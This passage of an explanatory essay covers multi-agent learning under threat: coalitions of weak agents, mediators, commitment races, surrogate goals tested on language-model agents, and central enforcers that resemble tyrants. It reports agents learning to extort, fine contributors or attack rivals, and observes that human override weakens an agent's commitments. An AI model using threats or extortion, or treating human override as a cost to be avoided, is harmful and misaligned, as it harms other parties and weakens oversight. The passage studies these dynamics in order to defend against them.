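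In *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), Chelărescu asked whether a group of agents could form a coalition against an identified enemy. Kretchmer and Crandall show that a group can do so when the enemy follows a fixed script and reveals itself in the first round. An enemy that learned to behave like everyone else until it was strong would be a much harder test.

### Holding out together

Targets of a threat can refuse together, which the CATs' victims cannot do. Suppose two Weaks each have a patch, and Strong can penalise only one Take per round. If both take, each has a half chance of being penalised and expects 1.5 units, more than the 1 it gets by yielding. If only one takes, Strong penalises it and it gets 0. Each should therefore take only if the other does, as in a stag hunt. Two simple learners that already yield would struggle to discover that taking together is better, because they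 usually explore at different times.

Strong can also defeat this resistance by ranking its targets, even though it can penalise only one of them. Suppose it penalises the first Weak whenever that Weak takes, and penalises the second only if the first has yielded. The first Weak then gets 0 from taking, whatever the second does, so it yields. The second is now the only target left, so it yields too.

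The Weaks could overcome this by sharing the loss. If both take, the first gets 0 and the second gets 3, so if the second paid the first 1.5, both would be better off than if they yielded. But the first would have to trust the second to pay, and Escape Room shows how that can go wrong.

### Mediators and mutual penalties

A mediator can solve some problems of trust by acting for every agent that agrees to it. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside self-interested agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator almost always defected. With a mediator, they let it act for them about 96 per cent of the time. It learned to cooperate only when both agents had joined, so an agent that stayed out could not take advantage of one that joined.

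Mediation was harder in larger groups. In a public good game, each of three agents can contribute 1 unit, and the group doubles the contributions and shares them equally. If the mediator contributes for its members whenever at least two agents join, the third agent gains 4/3 units by staying out and 1 by joining, so it stays out. With ten agents, a mediator that only maximised its members' total reward achieved almost nothing.

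Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained a second mediator to make joining at least as good as staying out. When two of three agents have joined, the theoretical solution is for them to contribute only 75 per cent of the time, which lowers the outsider's expected payoff to 1 and removes its reason to stay out. In groups of 10 and 25, this kind of mediator achieved more than 80 per cent of the possible gain.

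A voluntary mediator would do much less for Weak. The patch is worth 4 units whether Weak takes or yields, so a mediator that maximises the total has no reason to prefer either. Strong would also refuse to join for less than it could get alone, which is 3 units if its threat is credible. That would leave 1 unit for Weak. The mediator would prevent wasteful penalties but keep the division that the threat produced.

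Arming Weak deals with the imbalance more directly, because Strong's threat fails once Weak can credibly take enough in return. But a penalty large enough to deter can also be used to extort. When Schmid and colleagues let every agent fine others, some agents learned to fine contributors. In Perolat and colleagues' study, twelve armed foragers ended up tagging one another.

### Committing never to yield

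Weak could instead commit to taking the patch whatever happens, which would make a threat pointless. Unbending strategies use a similar idea against extortion.

This works only if Weak commits first. If both commit at the same time, Weak gets 0 and Strong gets 0.5. Each side therefore wants to move first, and Hammond and colleagues warn of a "commitment race" in which agents make incompatible commitments too early.

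Rigid commitments can also go wrong by mistake. Hammond and colleagues give the extreme example of the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They recommend keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, but they recognise that some commitments are credible only because no human can intervene. Letting humans call off an agent makes it safer, but also makes it easier to threaten because its commitments are less credible.

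The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests a more flexible version, in which each side commits to conflict only if the other rejects a stated split. Suppose Weak and Strong each have a 40 per cent chance of committing first, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they clash. Weak expects 1.6 units and Strong expects 1.7, so both would prefer to receive 2 units each.

The agents still have to agree on the split. Weak could reasonably demand 2.2 units and Strong 2.3, since either demand, if accepted, would leave the other agent better off than the race would. The demands add up to 4.5 units and only 4 are available, so the conflict happens anyway. The foundation acknowledges this weakness and proposes committing to a bargaining procedure instead of a single offer.

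### Redirecting the threat

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that the target's owner gives the agent but doesn't care about, and that other agents can threaten instead of the real one. The target is as willing to yield as before, but a failed threat is harmless. The Effective Altruism Foundation credits the idea to Tobias Baumann, who proposed it in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business leaves the market. The business owner tells their agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival follows through, the business is unharmed.

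In the patch game, suppose Weak reacts to Strong destroying 0.5 units of its own food exactly as it would to the normal penalty. If Weak defies one threat in five and Strong always follows through, Weak averages 0.8 units under the normal penalty and 1.4 under the surrogate one. Strong does equally well in both cases and still gets its way four times out of five, so a surrogate goal doesn't reduce exploitation or the concentration of power.

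Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to a surrogate threat, in this case a threat to burn money, as they would to a normal one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat, and compared how often the models gave in to each. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best. A close second was a method that detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as a normal one and asks the model to respond in a fresh context.

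The three-step method had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The tests used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some of these models needed elaborate prompts before they responded sensibly to threats. Without those prompts, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

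The experiment covered only the target's side, so it doesn't show that a threatener would switch to threatening the harmless surrogate goal. If the target cares equally about both goals, the threatener has no reason to switch. The foundation's version makes the surrogate slightly easier to threaten, which gives the threatener a reason to switch but could also attract more threats. Neither version would redirect an agent that benefits from the harm itself, like the ones in Gathering that shot rivals to get their apples.

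Another problem arises if Weak keeps learning from its real payoffs. It will find that it still gets 3 units when Strong destroys its own food, so it will stop yielding to the surrogate threat, and Strong will go back to the real penalty. To keep the surrogate credible, the designer would have to subtract the imaginary loss from Weak's training reward.

### The case for a single enforcer

All these remedies are meant to limit a strong penaliser, but a group may sometimes need one. Punishing others reduces an agent's own reward, and Tang and colleagues' ordinary learners never learned to do it effectively. A central enforcer can punish without waiting for its peers to share the burden.

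Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planning agent to three two-player games. After seeing what both players had done, the planner could give each one extra rewards or punishments to try to raise their total reward. Like LOLA, it calculated how its actions would change the players' next learning step. The table shows the probability that both players cooperated after 4,000 episodes, and after another 4,000 with the planner switched off.

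| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the stag hunt, cooperation lasted after the enforcer left because neither player gains by abandoning it alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the enforcer has to stay for cooperation to last. Two Weaks facing a Strong that can penalise only one of them are in the same position as the stag hunt players, so temporary help might be enough to get them to hold out together, provided Strong does not rank them.

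The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once defection was rare, and its rewards and punishments shrank towards zero. An effective enforcer therefore looks much like an effective Tyrant, since under both, the population is orderly and punishment is rare.

The difference lies in the enforcer's goal. Baumann and colleagues chose that goal for their planner, which had no reward of its own. Perolat and colleagues' lone tagger did have its own reward, and it protected its own territory while the other eleven agents exhausted the rest of the field. A marketplace that sells its own products has a similar conflict of interest.

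One safeguard is to allow the enforcer only to move reward between players, without adding, destroying or keeping any. It then cannot grow richer by punishing, which breaks the compounding loop, although it could still favour one player over another. Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner restricted in this way, and mutual cooperation still reached 91 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 99 per cent in Chicken, but only 69 per cent in the stag hunt. An enforcer also needs to know a lot about the agents it governs. When an unrestricted planner had to estimate the effects of its actions from observed play, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61 per cent.
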